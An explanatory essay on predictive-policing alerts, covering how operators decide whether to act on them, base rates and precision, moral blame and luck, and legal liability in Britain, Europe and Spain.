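# Blame for rejecting predictive-policing alerts, and the pressure to accept doubtful ones

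## What does a predictive-policing operator decide?

Predictive policing uses data about past events to estimate where crime is likely to happen next, or who is likely to commit it or be a victim of it, so that police can act beforehand. British forces have used such tools since at least 2004, according to *Data Analytics and Algorithmic Bias in Policing*, a 2019 briefing paper by Babuta and Oswald for the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank. The software produces an alert, which is a forecast, risk score or flag that marks a place or a person for police attention. The operator is the person in the police, whether a patrol officer, an analyst or a supervisor, who decides whether to act on the alert. Accepting an alert means acting on it as the system suggests, and rejecting it means seeing it and deciding not to.

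If an operator rejects an alert and the crime then happens, a superior, an inquiry or the victim's family may want to know why nobody acted on the warning. How well the operator can answer depends a great deal on the kind of system that produced the alert and on what the operator was supposed to do with it.

### Places, likely offenders and likely victims

Place forecasts use the times and locations of recorded crimes, often burglaries, to rank areas of a map by the chance of more. They go to the supervisors who plan patrols and the officers who carry them out. Accepting a forecast usually means sending a patrol to the marked area for part of a shift, which takes it away from other work. In British field trials, Babuta and Oswald report, mapping software was about twice as likely to predict the location of a crime as analysts picking areas by hand, yet many forces never went beyond short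 trials. Place forecasting still attracts new users. In February 2026, University of South Florida researchers and the Sarasota police began a pilot that is meant to help position patrols in real time, according to *Камери, алгоритми й поліція*, an article on the Ukrainian news site 24 Канал.

Systems that predict likely offenders score named people. The best-documented British example comes from Avon and Somerset Police, the force that covers Bristol. By 2019, its neighbourhood officers could use a phone app to see a risk profile, recalculated daily, for each offender registered in the area. *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted*, a June 2026 report by Wilding and Burgess of an investigation for Liberty Investigates and WIRED, says the force designed the app to hold data on around 300,000 people. Not everyone in the app has a score. The force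 told one man that he had only a profile, because nothing had linked him to an offence in the previous two years.

It is less clear how an officer should respond to a person's high score than how a patrol should respond to a marked street. The officer might visit the person, watch him more closely, raise his name at a meeting or just keep the score in mind. Durham Constabulary used its Harm Assessment Risk Tool for a much more definite choice. The tool sorted people by their likelihood of committing a violent or nonviolent offence over the next two years, and officers used the result when assessing whether someone was eligible for Checkpoint, a voluntary programme that deals with offenders outside the courts.

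Scores for possible victims look similar on a screen to scores for possible offenders, but staff are meant to respond with protection instead of suspicion. Police data scientists built one such model for Bristol City Council, to find children at risk of sexual exploitation. The charity Barnardo's supplied anonymised data on 1,000 children known to have suffered sexual abuse, and the model looked for similar children. Persistent absence from school, mental health concerns or a social link to someone already thought vulnerable could raise a child's score. Child-protection staff at the council received the results, and acting on them meant checking a child's circumstances, contacting other professionals and perhaps bringing the case to a meeting. Accepting an alert can still do harm. Rob Procter, a professor at the University of Warwick who advised an independent review of the project, warned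 Wilding and Burgess about the effect a single mistaken flag could have on a family.

The council had stopped using that model by June 2023, but the police went on scoring both offenders and victims. Avon and Somerset Police's *Predictive Data Science Models* (2025), a reply to a public records request, lists nine models in use on 1 June 2025. Three score the risk of reoffending: one in general, one for violence by adults and one for violence by children. Three more score the risk that someone will become a victim again. The other three search for crimes that staff have wrongly recorded as non-crimes, so they produce no alerts about places or people. Open Rights Group's *Safety Not Surveillance Bristol Townhall*, a notice for a public meeting on 1 October 2026, describes the force's crime-predicting tools as still in use. In June 2026 the British government launched a national centre, PoliceAI,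 to develop and spread artificial intelligence across police forces in England and Wales, so more officers may soon have alerts to answer.

### From the alert to the decision

Forces that use these systems stress that people stay in charge of them. Avon and Somerset Police's *Data science*, the force's public account of its methods, states that no model makes decisions automatically and that an officer finalises each one. It also says that the models do not calculate the likelihood of an event, but supply a "risk score" to aid professional judgement. This seems inconsistent with the 2025 list, which describes the models as measuring such things as the "risk of reoffending". If a score only ranks people, an officer can see from it that one man is a greater concern than another, but not whether either is at all likely to offend.

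Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, calls this gap between the machine's output and the officer's response the "handoff problem". Her remarks appear in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), the proceedings of an American workshop. She said that what officers do with a prediction may vary by agency and by officer. She gave the example of an officer who concentrates on a neighbourhood because he remembers several past forecasts about it, although no current forecast covers it. The software has shaped his patrol even though he has neither accepted nor rejected an alert.

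The person who acts on an alert may never see it. A September 2026 Techdirt article, based on reporting by 404 Media, describes US Border Patrol units that analyse Americans' financial activity and other data. The units pass intelligence to local police, who pull over drivers whom nobody suspects of a specific crime. An analyst who passes on an alert has accepted it. The officer who stops the car may know only that a federal agency is interested in it, which makes it hard to judge whether the prediction is doubtful.

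### Rejected, unanswered and unopened alerts

Suppose a system marks a man as likely to commit violence, no officer visits him, and he attacks someone. The file shows an alert and no action. An officer may have read the alert, weighed it against what she knew of the man and concluded that it was mistaken. A sergeant may have believed it but had nobody to send. Or no one may have opened the app containing the alert that week. Only the officer who weighed the alert rejected it, and only her judgement about the prediction is open to question.

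The sergeant's position is sometimes similar to hers. If he has ten alerts and enough staff for four, he may rank an alert last partly because he doubts it. If he has no one to send to any of them, whoever set the staffing is responsible. An alert may go unopened through plain neglect, or because staff got into the habit of ignoring alerts after many useless ones.

All of these responses occurred in Bristol, among council staff rather than police. In the independent review of the project, which Wilding and Burgess obtained, one worker would not cite the database in a meeting because they were not confident it was accurate. Another used to go through a list of 30 names, emailing colleagues and checking details, but this took so much time that they "kind of stopped doing that". Gary Davies, who had led the council's data team, said that staff did not really use the scores in their judgements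 because they neither understood nor valued the scores. These are recollections and do not show how common each response was. They do show how easily one response can turn into another, since the worker who had checked all 30 names later left the list alone.

The police evidence in Babuta and Oswald's paper is thinner still, but one officer they interviewed said, "Officers often disagree with the algorithm," and welcomed this as a sign that colleagues were using their professional judgement. However, an officer can think an alert is wrong and still act on it, and a record of actions taken would not show that doubt.

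### Two errors and four outcomes

Once an operator has made a decision, the predicted event either happens or does not.

| | The event happens | The event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator accepts** | Police acted on a correct warning but did not prevent the event | Police prevented the event, or it was never going to happen (a wrong acceptance) |
| **Operator rejects** | A wrong rejection | The operator was right to doubt the alert |

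A wrong rejection is a rejected alert followed by the predicted event, even if the decision to reject it was reasonable. A wrong acceptance is an accepted alert about a place or person where the event would not have happened even without police action. It harms the person whom police stop or watch without cause, and whoever needed the patrol elsewhere. It shares a cell of the table with successful prevention because, as Babuta and Oswald point out, authorities who intervene cannot know what would have happened if they had not. This error therefore often stays hidden.

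Neither term means the same as an unreasonable rejection, which is one that the information available at the time did not support, whatever happened next. An officer who dismisses a well-supported alert because his shift is nearly over has rejected it unreasonably, even if no crime follows. A rejection made for excellent reasons is still reasonable if the crime then occurs.

How often will that happen to a careful officer? The answer turns on precision, the share of a system's alerts that are right, and precision depends heavily on how rare the predicted event is. Imagine a force that scores 10,000 people, of whom 100 will commit a certain offence in the coming year. The system flags 80 of those 100, which sounds impressive. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 people who will not commit the offence, or one in ten of them. The force now has 1,070 alerts, and its precision is

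80 ÷ (80 + 990) = 80 ÷ 1,070 ≈ 7.5%.

More than nine in ten of the alerts concern people who will not do what the system predicts. The alerts are still informative, because a flagged person is more than thirty times as likely to offend as an unflagged one. But only 20 of the 8,930 unflagged people will offend, about 0.2%, so a flagged person's chance of offending is still below 10%.

The same system would have much higher precision if the offence were more common. If 1,000 of the 10,000 people were going to offend, and it still caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest, precision would rise to 47%. If only 10 were going to offend, precision would fall to 0.8%. Overall accuracy doesn't show this. The system in the original example classifies 89.9% of people correctly, but one that flagged nobody would score 99%. Precision in real systems varies widely. Avon and Somerset gave a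 figure of 75.5% for its general offender model in 2025, while audit data for a burglary model, which the force says it never deployed, showed less than 10%.

An operator who sees only the flag has about a 92.5% chance of being right when she rejects one of those 1,070 alerts. If the person turns out to be one of the 80, her rejection was wrong, but she had the same evidence as in the 990 cases where rejecting the alert would have been right. If the alerts are independent of one another, the odds are about even that at least one of her first nine rejections will be followed by the offence.

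So an event that follows such an alert does not show that rejecting it was unreasonable. To show that, an investigator would have to establish separately what was at stake and what the operator knew before the event. A 7.5% chance of a killing could easily justify a telephone call or a visit, and the operator may have known something that was missing from the system's data, such as a threat reported that morning.

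### Blame, accountability and liability

An operator who wrongly rejects an alert may face blame, accountability or liability, terms that people use interchangeably in ordinary speech. Blame is the judgement that she did something wrong and is at fault for it. Accountability is having to explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences. Liability is a legal obligation to pay compensation or accept punishment for a decision, and it may fall on the operator or on the state. An operator can therefore be accountable for a rejection, explain it well and deserve no blame, and a court can order a state to pay compensation without anyone having found a particular operator at fault.

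Reformers often ask for more accountability. *Demand Limits on Police AI*, a petition by the human rights group Liberty, calls for "a named, accountable human" behind every AI-assisted decision, with clear consequences for misuse. The petition is mainly concerned with people harmed by these tools, but such a rule would attach a name to rejected alerts as well as accepted ones. An officer might reasonably wonder which decision is more likely to lead to a complaint.

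If an operator concludes that rejecting alerts is riskier than accepting them, she may start to make defensive decisions, choosing the option that is easiest to justify later over the one she thinks best. From outside, this would look like automation bias, in which people rely too much on a machine's output because they trust it or fail to check it. Davies had automation bias in mind when he warned that staff might "see the computer say something" and stop using their own judgement. A defensive operator uses her judgement but then overrides it. The claim to be tested is that fear of blame for wrong rejections makes predictive-policing operators accept alerts they doubt.

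## When does an operator deserve blame for rejecting an alert that proved right?

Suppose a system marks a man as likely to commit serious violence. An operator reads the alert, thinks it mistaken and sends nobody. A week later the man kills his former partner. The operator may not deserve moral blame. She had a warning she could have acted on, she chose not to, and a woman died, but none of this shows that she decided badly. Whether a court or disciplinary panel could punish her is a separate question with its own standards.

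Warnings differ in strength. If a neighbour rings to say that the man is on his way to the woman's house with a knife, the operator learns of a specific event and has a reason to expect it. A risk score rarely gives her either. In the example of the force with 1,070 alerts, she had the same warning about 990 people who would do nothing, so an alert was much weaker evidence than the neighbour's call.

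Whether an operator could have acted on an alert depends partly on staff. A sergeant with ten alerts and enough staff for four could have acted on any one of them, but not on all ten. If a killing follows one of the six he left, a critic can correctly say that he could have sent someone, but the same is true of the other five. He deserves blame only if he had a better reason to send an officer to the man named in that alert than to one of the four people his officers did visit.

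Operators also reject alerts for very different reasons. One may turn down the visit because she spoke to the man yesterday and has arranged for his probation officer to see him. Another may turn it down because she does not regard violence between former partners as police business. The rejection also may not have caused the death that followed, since a police visit on Tuesday does not necessarily prevent a killing on Friday. If nothing the operator could have done would have saved the woman, the operator may be at fault for a careless decision, but hardly for the death.

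The case for blame therefore also requires that the rejection was unreasonable, given what the operator could have known at the time.

### Control, knowledge and fault

Most philosophical accounts of blame require that a person had some control over what she did, knew or should have known what was at stake, and was at fault, for example through carelessness or indifference. An operator who cannot see how the software made the score, and who has a few minutes to respond, may seem not to meet the knowledge requirement. *Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021), a paper on computer-supported decisions in organisations, treats the skills and knowledge to understand and question the system as a precondition of responsibility. Many police officers lack that understanding. *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*, a review of the American debate, cites the sociologist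 Sarah Brayne, who spent time with Los Angeles officers as they used prediction software. Most of them admitted that they did not understand how or why the algorithm worked.

This condition should not be taken literally, because it would excuse nearly everyone who uses such a tool, including an officer who deletes alerts unread. People respond sensibly to smoke alarms without knowing how the sensor works, as long as they know roughly how often it gives false alarms. The operator likewise needs to know what the score predicts, over what period, how often alerts of this kind are right and what sort of information goes into them. If her force has told her these things, she cannot excuse a rejection by saying that she did not understand the mathematics. If she does not know them because she skipped the training, she is to blame for her ignorance. If her force never told her, she had no way to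 judge how much weight the alert deserved, and much of the fault lies with whoever gave her the tool.

A shortage of time limits blame in a similar way. An operator with five minutes can fairly be expected to check the man's record or call a colleague, but not to find a fact that would have taken an afternoon to uncover. Her managers set the five-minute limit, and in doing so accepted that some decisions would be poor. Adensamer and colleagues observe that the staff who must use these systems usually have no say in introducing them. Managers expect them to decide faster than before and to check suggestions they may only partly understand, while still holding them responsible for the result.

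Even an unreasonable rejection does not always deserve blame. An exhausted operator at the end of a double shift may misread a clear record, and anyone who knew about the shift would blame her less. An operator can also behave badly when rejecting an alert is reasonable. Suppose an officer dismisses a nearly worthless alert because he can't be bothered to get up. He is lazy, and his sergeant has good reason to complain, but a conscientious colleague with the same information would also have rejected the alert, so if the crime then happens, his laziness made no difference.

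### Identical decisions, different results

Suppose operators in two towns receive identical alerts about two similar men. Both spend five minutes on the file and reject the alert for the same reasons. One man later kills someone and the other does not. Does the operator who rejected the alert about the killer deserve more blame?

The philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel named this problem moral luck in a pair of papers in 1976. Most people believe that a person deserves blame only for what she controls, yet they also blame more harshly when things turn out badly. By the first belief, the two operators are equally at fault, because neither controlled what happened after she closed the file, and their cases differ only in what somebody else did a week later.

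Nagel thought our tendency to blame people more when their actions turn out badly was too deeply rooted to dismiss as a mistake. A driver who neglects his brakes and kills a child has something far worse on his conscience than one who neglects them and meets nobody. Once we start to discount luck, it is also hard to stop, because people do not choose their temperament, their upbringing or the situations that test them. If we ignored all of these, there might be little left to judge. Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel a regret that no bystander feels, and we would think less of him if he shrugged it off. By the same reasoning, an operator who rejected an alert before a killing may rightly feel that the death concerns her in particular, and she may owe the family an honest account of what she did.

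Bad luck can add to the blame for a decision only if the decision was at fault. Even Nagel held that a driver who is entirely without fault may feel terrible but has no cause to reproach himself. If the two operators rejected their alerts reasonably, neither deserves blame, whichever side is right in the dispute about moral luck.

The dispute does matter if both rejections were unreasonable. One attractive compromise is that the unlucky operator is to blame for a death as well as a careless decision, but is no more blameworthy as a person than the lucky one. A police force has a practical reason to take this view, because the lucky operator will keep answering alerts and is just as likely to be careless again.

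A killing is still a good reason to examine the decision that came before it. Suppose that one rejection in ten is unreasonable, and that the predicted event follows 20% of the unreasonable rejections and 7.5% of the reasonable ones. Out of 1,000 rejections, the event will follow about 20 of the 100 unreasonable ones and about 68 of the 900 reasonable ones. Once the event has happened, the chance that the rejection was unreasonable is

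20 ÷ (20 + 68) ≈ 23%.

On these invented figures, the event more than doubles the original 10% chance that the rejection was unreasonable, which justifies an investigation. But more than three-quarters of the wrong rejections were reasonable. An investigator also has to allow for hindsight, which makes past events look easier to foresee than they were.

### Disagreeing with a better predictor

So far, the operator has had to justify her decision using the information she had. That information includes the system's track record. If the system predicts crime better than she does, she may need a special reason to reject its alert.

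Writers on medical ethics have argued about this in more detail than writers on policing. Grote and Berens (2020), in *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare*, imagine a dermatologist and an algorithm that disagree, with similar confidence, about a possible skin cancer. They note that the algorithm has probably learned from the opinions of several experts, and conclude that "deferring would seem like a reasonable choice" (quoted in Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026, *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*), though they do not believe that algorithms simply improve medicine.

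That reason does not carry over to most predictive policing. A burglary forecast draws on recorded burglaries, not on the pooled verdicts of experienced detectives, so the case for deferring has to rest on how well the system has performed. *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* describes a field comparison in Los Angeles in which PredPol, a widely used place-forecasting program, predicted 4.7% of crimes and human analysts predicted 2.2%. The law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson responded, "Maybe both the algorithm and the analyst are terrible". An officer looking at one marked street also needs to know the program's precision, the share of marked streets where a crime occurs, but these figures give the share of crimes that were predicted. And the analysts were choosing areas on a map, so the 2.2% does not show how well an officer who had walked down the street that morning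 would have done.

Kempt and Saskia Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, have a different reason for thinking that the human has more to explain. Two doctors who disagree about a diagnosis can exchange reasons until one persuades the other or both see that they need more tests. A doctor who disagrees with a diagnostic system may not ignore its answer, but she cannot question it either, so the burden of proof falls on her. Kempt and Nagel propose that she ask another doctor. They do not think that the system's good track record can settle the disagreement, because it is a "global argument" for trusting the system and not a reason specific to this patient. They compare her to a doctor whose excellent colleague disagrees with her and then dies before explaining why. She may not simply adopt the colleague's diagnosis, however good his record was, because he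 can no longer take responsibility for it.

Jongsma and Sand reply in *Agree to disagree* that the burden of proof should be symmetrical. A doctor who agrees with a system should also have to justify herself, since both can be wrong. Kempt and Nagel also seem too quick to set the track record aside. A sensible doctor would look again at the scan after her colleague's death because he was so often right. Similarly, if three-quarters of a system's alerts are right and an operator knows nothing that distinguishes this man from the others it has flagged, her best estimate is a 75% chance that the alert about him is right. She would need a good reason to go much lower. If only 7.5% of alerts are right, the track record supports her doubt.

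But the record must be for alerts of the same kind. The precision of Avon and Somerset's models varied so much that an officer there who heard only that "the system is usually right" would have learned very little.

Blame also depends on how much harm obeying the alert could do. Pozzi and colleagues recall an accident at the Alton Towers theme park in 2015, when someone overruled a rollercoaster's computerised safety system and five people were seriously injured. Leaving a ride halted for a few more minutes does almost no harm, so only a very good reason could justify restarting it. Obeying a policing alert can do a great deal of harm if it sends officers to the home of a man who has done nothing.

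### What counts as a reason to overrule it?

The most convincing reason for rejecting an alert is a relevant fact that the system lacks. Pozzi and colleagues imagine a system that recommends a full dose of blood thinners for a 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung, while his doctor prefers to wait and monitor. She can see that he is stable, and she has listened to his worries about bleeding after earlier treatment. The system's recommendation is based on scans and on results from similar patients. The doctor's preference and the system's recommendation may both have been reasonable given the evidence available to each.

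A police operator may likewise know that a flagged man went into hospital on Monday, or that builders have demolished the garages in an area marked for car theft. The effect of such knowledge can be calculated. Among the 1,070 alerts, the odds that a flagged person would offend were 80 to 990. If the operator learns something about one of these people that is five times as common among those who will not offend as among those who will, the odds become 80 to 4,950, and the probability falls from 7.5% to 1.6%. If she instead hears about a threat made that morning, and such threats are ten times as common among those who will offend, the odds become 800 to 990, and the probability rises to 45%. If she rejects the alert without taking the threat into account, she can't defend herself by pointing to the system's low precision.

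The calculation works only if the score does not already include the fact. If the system lowered the man's score because he had gone two years without an arrest, an officer who discounts the score for the same reason has counted the two years twice. The comparison with a smoke alarm fails here because an operator can judge the alert's general reliability without knowing how the system works, but she cannot tell which of her own facts the score already includes unless somebody has told her what went into it.

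An operator who knows how a score was calculated may have reason to distrust it. The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, gave people points for past arrests and suspected offences, and extra points if they appeared in five or more crime reports, even as a victim or witness. According to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*, a higher total meant that the office considered someone more likely to commit a crime. A deputy who found that many of a shopkeeper's points came from reporting break-ins would have good reason to discount those points.

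Hunches are harder to assess. Pozzi and colleagues defend the "gut feeling" that doctors acquire over years of practice, which may be valuable even when they cannot put it into words. An officer who has dealt with a family for ten years may have something similar. But a police hunch about a stranger may be just prejudice, and an officer seldom finds out whether it was right, so it deserves much less weight than a fact she can name.

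An operator's opinion can also be hard to separate from the machine's. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, worry that a doctor who sees the system's answer first may fit her own diagnosis to it, so they want her to decide before consulting the system. A police operator usually has no opinion about a person until the alert appears, so she seldom has an independent first judgement to compare with it.

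Instead of choosing between the operator's estimate and the system's, one could combine them. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes a "peer model" in which the doctor's probabilities and the algorithm's are added together and rescaled. If the operator thought the chance of violence was 1% and the system's alerts were right 7.5% of the time, the combined figure would be about 4%. That might be sensible if she had reached her 1% independently. If she had started from the 7.5% and lowered it because the man was in hospital, her estimate would already include the system's, and averaging the two would discard part of what she knew.

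An operator may reject an alert without disputing the prediction. She may accept that a man has a 7.5% chance of offending and still believe that a visit from uniformed officers would do his children more harm than good. The system is no better placed to judge that, because it predicts only offences, not the harm of a visit. She still has to defend her judgement about the harm, and she should have considered gentler responses, just as the doctor in the example could give a shorter course of blood thinners instead of choosing between the full dose and nothing. If a phone call would have taken very little effort and she did not make one, she is much harder to defend, even if she was right to refuse the visit.

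### The moral crumple zone

People may blame an operator for failures that are mostly the fault of others. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human in an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator takes the blame for an accident she could not fully control, which protects the technology's reputation. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. American news coverage focused more on the pilots' confusion than on the fact that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors.

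Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone does not seem at first to fit an operator who rejects a correct alert. Elish defines it by what happens when the overall system malfunctions, and here the prediction came true. The operator also had a real choice about whether to accept the alert, so she appears to have caused the failure herself.

However, the operators in one of Elish's own cases also overruled a safety system that was working. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, emergency pumps started automatically to cool the reactor, and the operators switched them off. A journalist later remarked that the plant would have recovered if they had left the pumps alone. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but still counts them as a moral crumple zone. Other people had made their mistake likely. A valve had jammed open and water was draining away, but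 the control room did not show this clearly, and misleading readings convinced the operators that there was too much water. Managers had also kept the reactor running despite knowing for weeks about trouble with the clogged pipe that set off the emergency.

The same can happen with a police alert. Suppose a force sends its staff hundreds of alerts a month, never tells them how many are right and gives them five minutes for each. An operator who has checked 40 alerts and found nothing dismisses the next one, which turns out to be correct. The software was right this time, but together the software, staffing and management had led her to expect a false alarm. If everyone then blames her, the force avoids questions about its own choices. The correct alert may even improve the software's reputation, because a death makes people remember the one accurate prediction while the 990 mistaken alerts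 go unnoticed.

Elish expects moral crumple zones to form mainly in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised accident. A killing after a rejected alert would often be highly publicised. Her contrasting case is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The public learned of the accidents nearly two years after the first overdose. By then investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and newspapers blamed the computer.

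Elish warns that blame can be misplaced, but that alone does not make a particular operator innocent. Someone still has to find out what the operator knew and could have done. Blame can also be shared. The force may be at fault for sending her too many false alerts, and she may also be at fault for failing to open a record that described a threat made that morning. If she had a clear record, enough time and a free patrol, and dismissed the alert because she wanted to go home, she is being blamed for her own failure.

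## Can the law or police discipline punish a wrong rejection?

If someone is killed after an operator rejects an alert, the victim's family may sue, and the force may start disciplinary proceedings against the operator. A disciplinary panel may punish the operator even if the lawsuit fails because the force broke no duty to the victim.

The force or the state faces most of the legal risk. No court or disciplinary panel is known to have punished an officer for rejecting an algorithmic alert. Such a case may still exist, because forces handle much minor discipline in private, and a court can rule on a missed warning without mentioning the software that produced it.

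### The state's duty to protect life

Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries including Britain, protects the right to life. It forbids a state to kill unlawfully, and it sometimes obliges the police to protect one person from another. The European Court of Human Rights explained when this duty arises in *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998). A London schoolteacher had become obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman. Police knew of several disturbing incidents, including damage to the family's home and car, but the teacher was still free when he shot the boy and killed his father. To succeed under Article 2, the family had to show that the authorities knew or ought to have known of "a real and immediate risk to the life of an identified individual", and that the authorities failed to take reasonable steps within their powers to avoid it. The court decided that the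 family had not shown this.

The judges kept the test narrow because they did not want to place an impossible burden on police, who cannot foresee everything people do and have to choose where to send limited staff. The sergeant who had staff for only four of his ten alerts could make the same argument.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Kurt v. Austria* (2021) is the leading judgment on how police should assess such risks. On 22 May 2012, Senay Kurt told Austrian police that her husband had choked and raped her. She said that since March he had threatened every day to kill her, or to kill their children in front of her. The police interviewed the whole family that day, checked whether the husband owned a gun and barred him from the home. They recorded his earlier violence, its escalation and his tendency to play it down. A prosecutor decided not to detain him. Three days later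 he went to his son's school, which the barring order did not cover, and shot the boy dead.

The court looked only at what the authorities knew before the shooting and found no breach of Article 2. The husband had aimed his violence and threats mainly at his wife, and the judges did not think police could have recognized a real and immediate risk to the boy's life. They also described the duty to protect as one "of means, not of result", so police who respond properly to a known risk do not breach it just because their response fails.

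However, the judgment also requires police to look for the risk. In domestic violence cases, they must make their own assessment instead of relying only on the victim's account, and consider everyone who might be in danger. 5 Essex Chambers' *Kurt v Austria*, a summary by British barristers, divides the test into whether the police assessed the risk adequately and whether they then took adequate and proportionate measures. A force could fail the first part if nobody opened an alert about a woman who had reported violence. It would have a much better defence if an operator had opened the alert, checked the facts and reasonably concluded that it was mistaken.

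Kurt lost by ten votes to seven. According to the Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Kurt v Austria*, the minority would have asked whether the authorities had taken every reasonable measure with "a real prospect of altering the outcome". By that standard, an operator's failure to make an easy phone call would count heavily against her force.

### Does an alert mean that police "ought to have known"?

A logged alert makes it hard for a force to deny that it had the information. Whether the operator read it matters little, because the test includes what the authorities ought to have known. But the family would still have to show that the information revealed a real and immediate risk to the life of an identified person, and most predictive-policing alerts do not reveal such a risk.

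A place forecast marks a street without identifying anyone. An offender score identifies a possible attacker, but usually not the person he might attack. It may also cover the next two years, which is hard to describe as immediate, although English judges have interpreted the word broadly to mean a risk that is "present and continuing". A victim score fits the test best because it names the person in danger. In *Kurt*, the European Court of Human Rights also relaxed the meaning of "immediate" for domestic violence, which often follows a pattern of escalating attacks. Police may have to act even if they cannot predict exactly when or where the next attack will happen.

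Neither *Osman* nor *Kurt* sets how probable a death must be before the risk is "real". In the earlier example, 7.5% of alerts were right, but a man with a 7.5% chance of committing some offence has a far smaller chance of killing someone. The same problem arises with VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk to women who report violence by a partner. García Ortiz and Molina Sánchez (2023) point out in *Sistemas algorítmicos y prevención de la violencia contra las mujeres* that its designers built it to predict further violence, not murder. The Spanish authorities did not add a separate scale for lethal attacks until 2019.

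The families who have won such cases relied on facts from which any officer could have understood the danger without a software score. *Kurt* cites *Opuz v Turkey*, in which a man killed his mother-in-law after six reported episodes of violence and after prowling around his wife's property with knives and guns. It also cites *Talpis v Italy*, in which the attacker had a police record and police had already dealt with him twice, drunk, on the night of the fatal attack.

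So an alert may matter most for what an operator finds when she follows it up. If she opens a flagged man's file and reads that he threatened his wife with a knife yesterday, her force now knows about the threat, whatever she thinks of the score. If the file records no such threat, the family would have to argue that the score was enough by itself. Neither *Osman* nor *Kurt* decides whether a score alone could be enough.

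*Kurt* gives some support to an operator who disagrees with a score. The judges said that standard checklists can help make an assessment comprehensive, but that the judgment of well-trained officers is "essential in each case". They accepted the Austrian assessment although it had followed no standardised procedure, a gap that the Oxford Human Rights Hub thought deserved more criticism. They also considered it important for police to keep some basic record of how they assessed the risk. In court, that record could help either side, because it may prove that the operator had a good reason or that she knew about the knife.

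### Spain pays for a low score

Spanish courts have come closer than the courts in these cases to judging an officer's response to an algorithm. An officer using VioGén fills in a form about the violence, the attacker and the victim, and the software assigns a risk level. In 2016 the levels ran from *no apreciado* (no risk detected) to extreme, and each carried its own police protection measures. Officers could not lower the level. They could raise it if they thought it too low, but they rarely did.

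*La responsabilidad patrimonial del Estado por defectuoso control de la valoración* (Magro Servet, 2021) describes the case of a woman in the province of Seville who reported her husband to the Civil Guard, a national police force, in September 2016 and asked for a protection order. The system put her at the lowest risk level, and the officers did not raise it. A judge refused the order, and a month later her husband killed her. On 30 September 2020 the Audiencia Nacional, a court that hears claims against the central government, ordered the state to pay €20,000 to each of her parents and €70,000 to each of her two children, a total of €180,000.

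The officers had agreed with the software, which had given them no warning, so they had not rejected an alert. Following the software did not protect the state. The court accepted that the officers had carried out the protocol's formal steps, but held that the police had failed to recognise a risk they could have foreseen.

Much of the evidence for this came from a dissenting opinion in the Council of State, which advises the Spanish government and had recommended rejecting the claim. The court praised the dissent. A medical report had recorded injuries to the woman's face, neck and chest, and she had said that her husband forced her to have sex. Five days after her complaint, he walked uninvited into a council office where staff were interviewing her, and she trembled so badly that she could hardly speak. The Civil Guard was in contact with that office six days before her death, but did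 not revise the level. As in *Opuz* and *Talpis*, the authorities had strong evidence of danger that did not depend on a score.

The ruling is less careful about hindsight than *Kurt*. The dissent began by asserting that the woman's death was enough to show that the rating was wrong. The death alone could not show that the officers had been unreasonable to accept the rating, but the dissent's other evidence supports that conclusion much better. A factual conflict also remains unresolved, since the court said police had followed the protocol while the dissent found no trace of the required forms.

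Legal writers describe the error differently. Estévez Mendoza, in *Inteligencia artificial y violencia contra las mujeres*, calls it a miscalculation, which suggests a fault in the software, while Magro Servet blames an inadequate investigation. The difference would matter to an officer accused of leaving a risk level too low.

Families can win more easily under Spanish law than under the *Osman* test. Molina Sánchez (2026), in *Violencia de género y omisión administrativa*, explains that the statute on state liability does not formally require fault. A claimant must show that a public service caused harm that she had no legal duty to bear. Many Spanish scholars dislike this rule, and courts sometimes in effect require fault but call it something else. Molina Sánchez thinks the state should owe nothing if police acted lawfully and the man attacked anyway.

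The state can also owe compensation for failing to protect someone even when no police score is involved. In *Sentencia nº 1263/2018* (2018), Spain's Supreme Court awarded €600,000 to a woman whose former partner had killed their daughter during an unsupervised visit that a court had allowed.

Under VioGén, the nearest thing to a wrong rejection would be a high rating that police answered with weaker protection than the rules required, followed by an attack. Molina Sánchez argues that the state should be liable in such a case. The hard part is causation, because nobody can know whether the missing patrol would have saved the woman. She proposes to compensate the family for the lost chance of preventing the harm:

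compensation = value of the harm × probability that proper protection would have prevented it.

If a court valued the harm at €200,000 and thought that proper protection would have had a 40% chance of preventing it, the state would pay €80,000. Molina Sánchez would award nothing if the chance was below 10%, and full compensation if it was above 75%. Other scholars would set different thresholds, but Spanish courts already use the general approach in medical cases. The chance of preventing the harm is different from the precision of the alert, because an alert may be very likely to be right about an attack that no available patrol could have stopped.

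Molina Sánchez also wants the state to prove that it assigned the right risk level and carried out the measures. The police hold the records, and in practice the woman learns only her risk level. If the state had to prove this, a force that could not explain why an operator gave less protection than the system prescribed would probably lose the case.

### Suing the police in Britain and America

A family in England or Wales will usually find it hard to sue the police for negligence. In *Michael v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2015), Joanna Michael had called the emergency number to say that her former partner had attacked her and was coming back to kill her. A neighbouring force took the call and graded it as needing an immediate response. It did not pass on the threat to kill, and South Wales Police gave the call a lower priority. Her former partner stabbed her to death before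 officers arrived.

The Supreme Court held, by five votes to two, that the police had owed her no duty of care in negligence. Under English law, people are not generally liable for failing to prevent harm caused by somebody else, and the majority saw no reason to treat the police differently.

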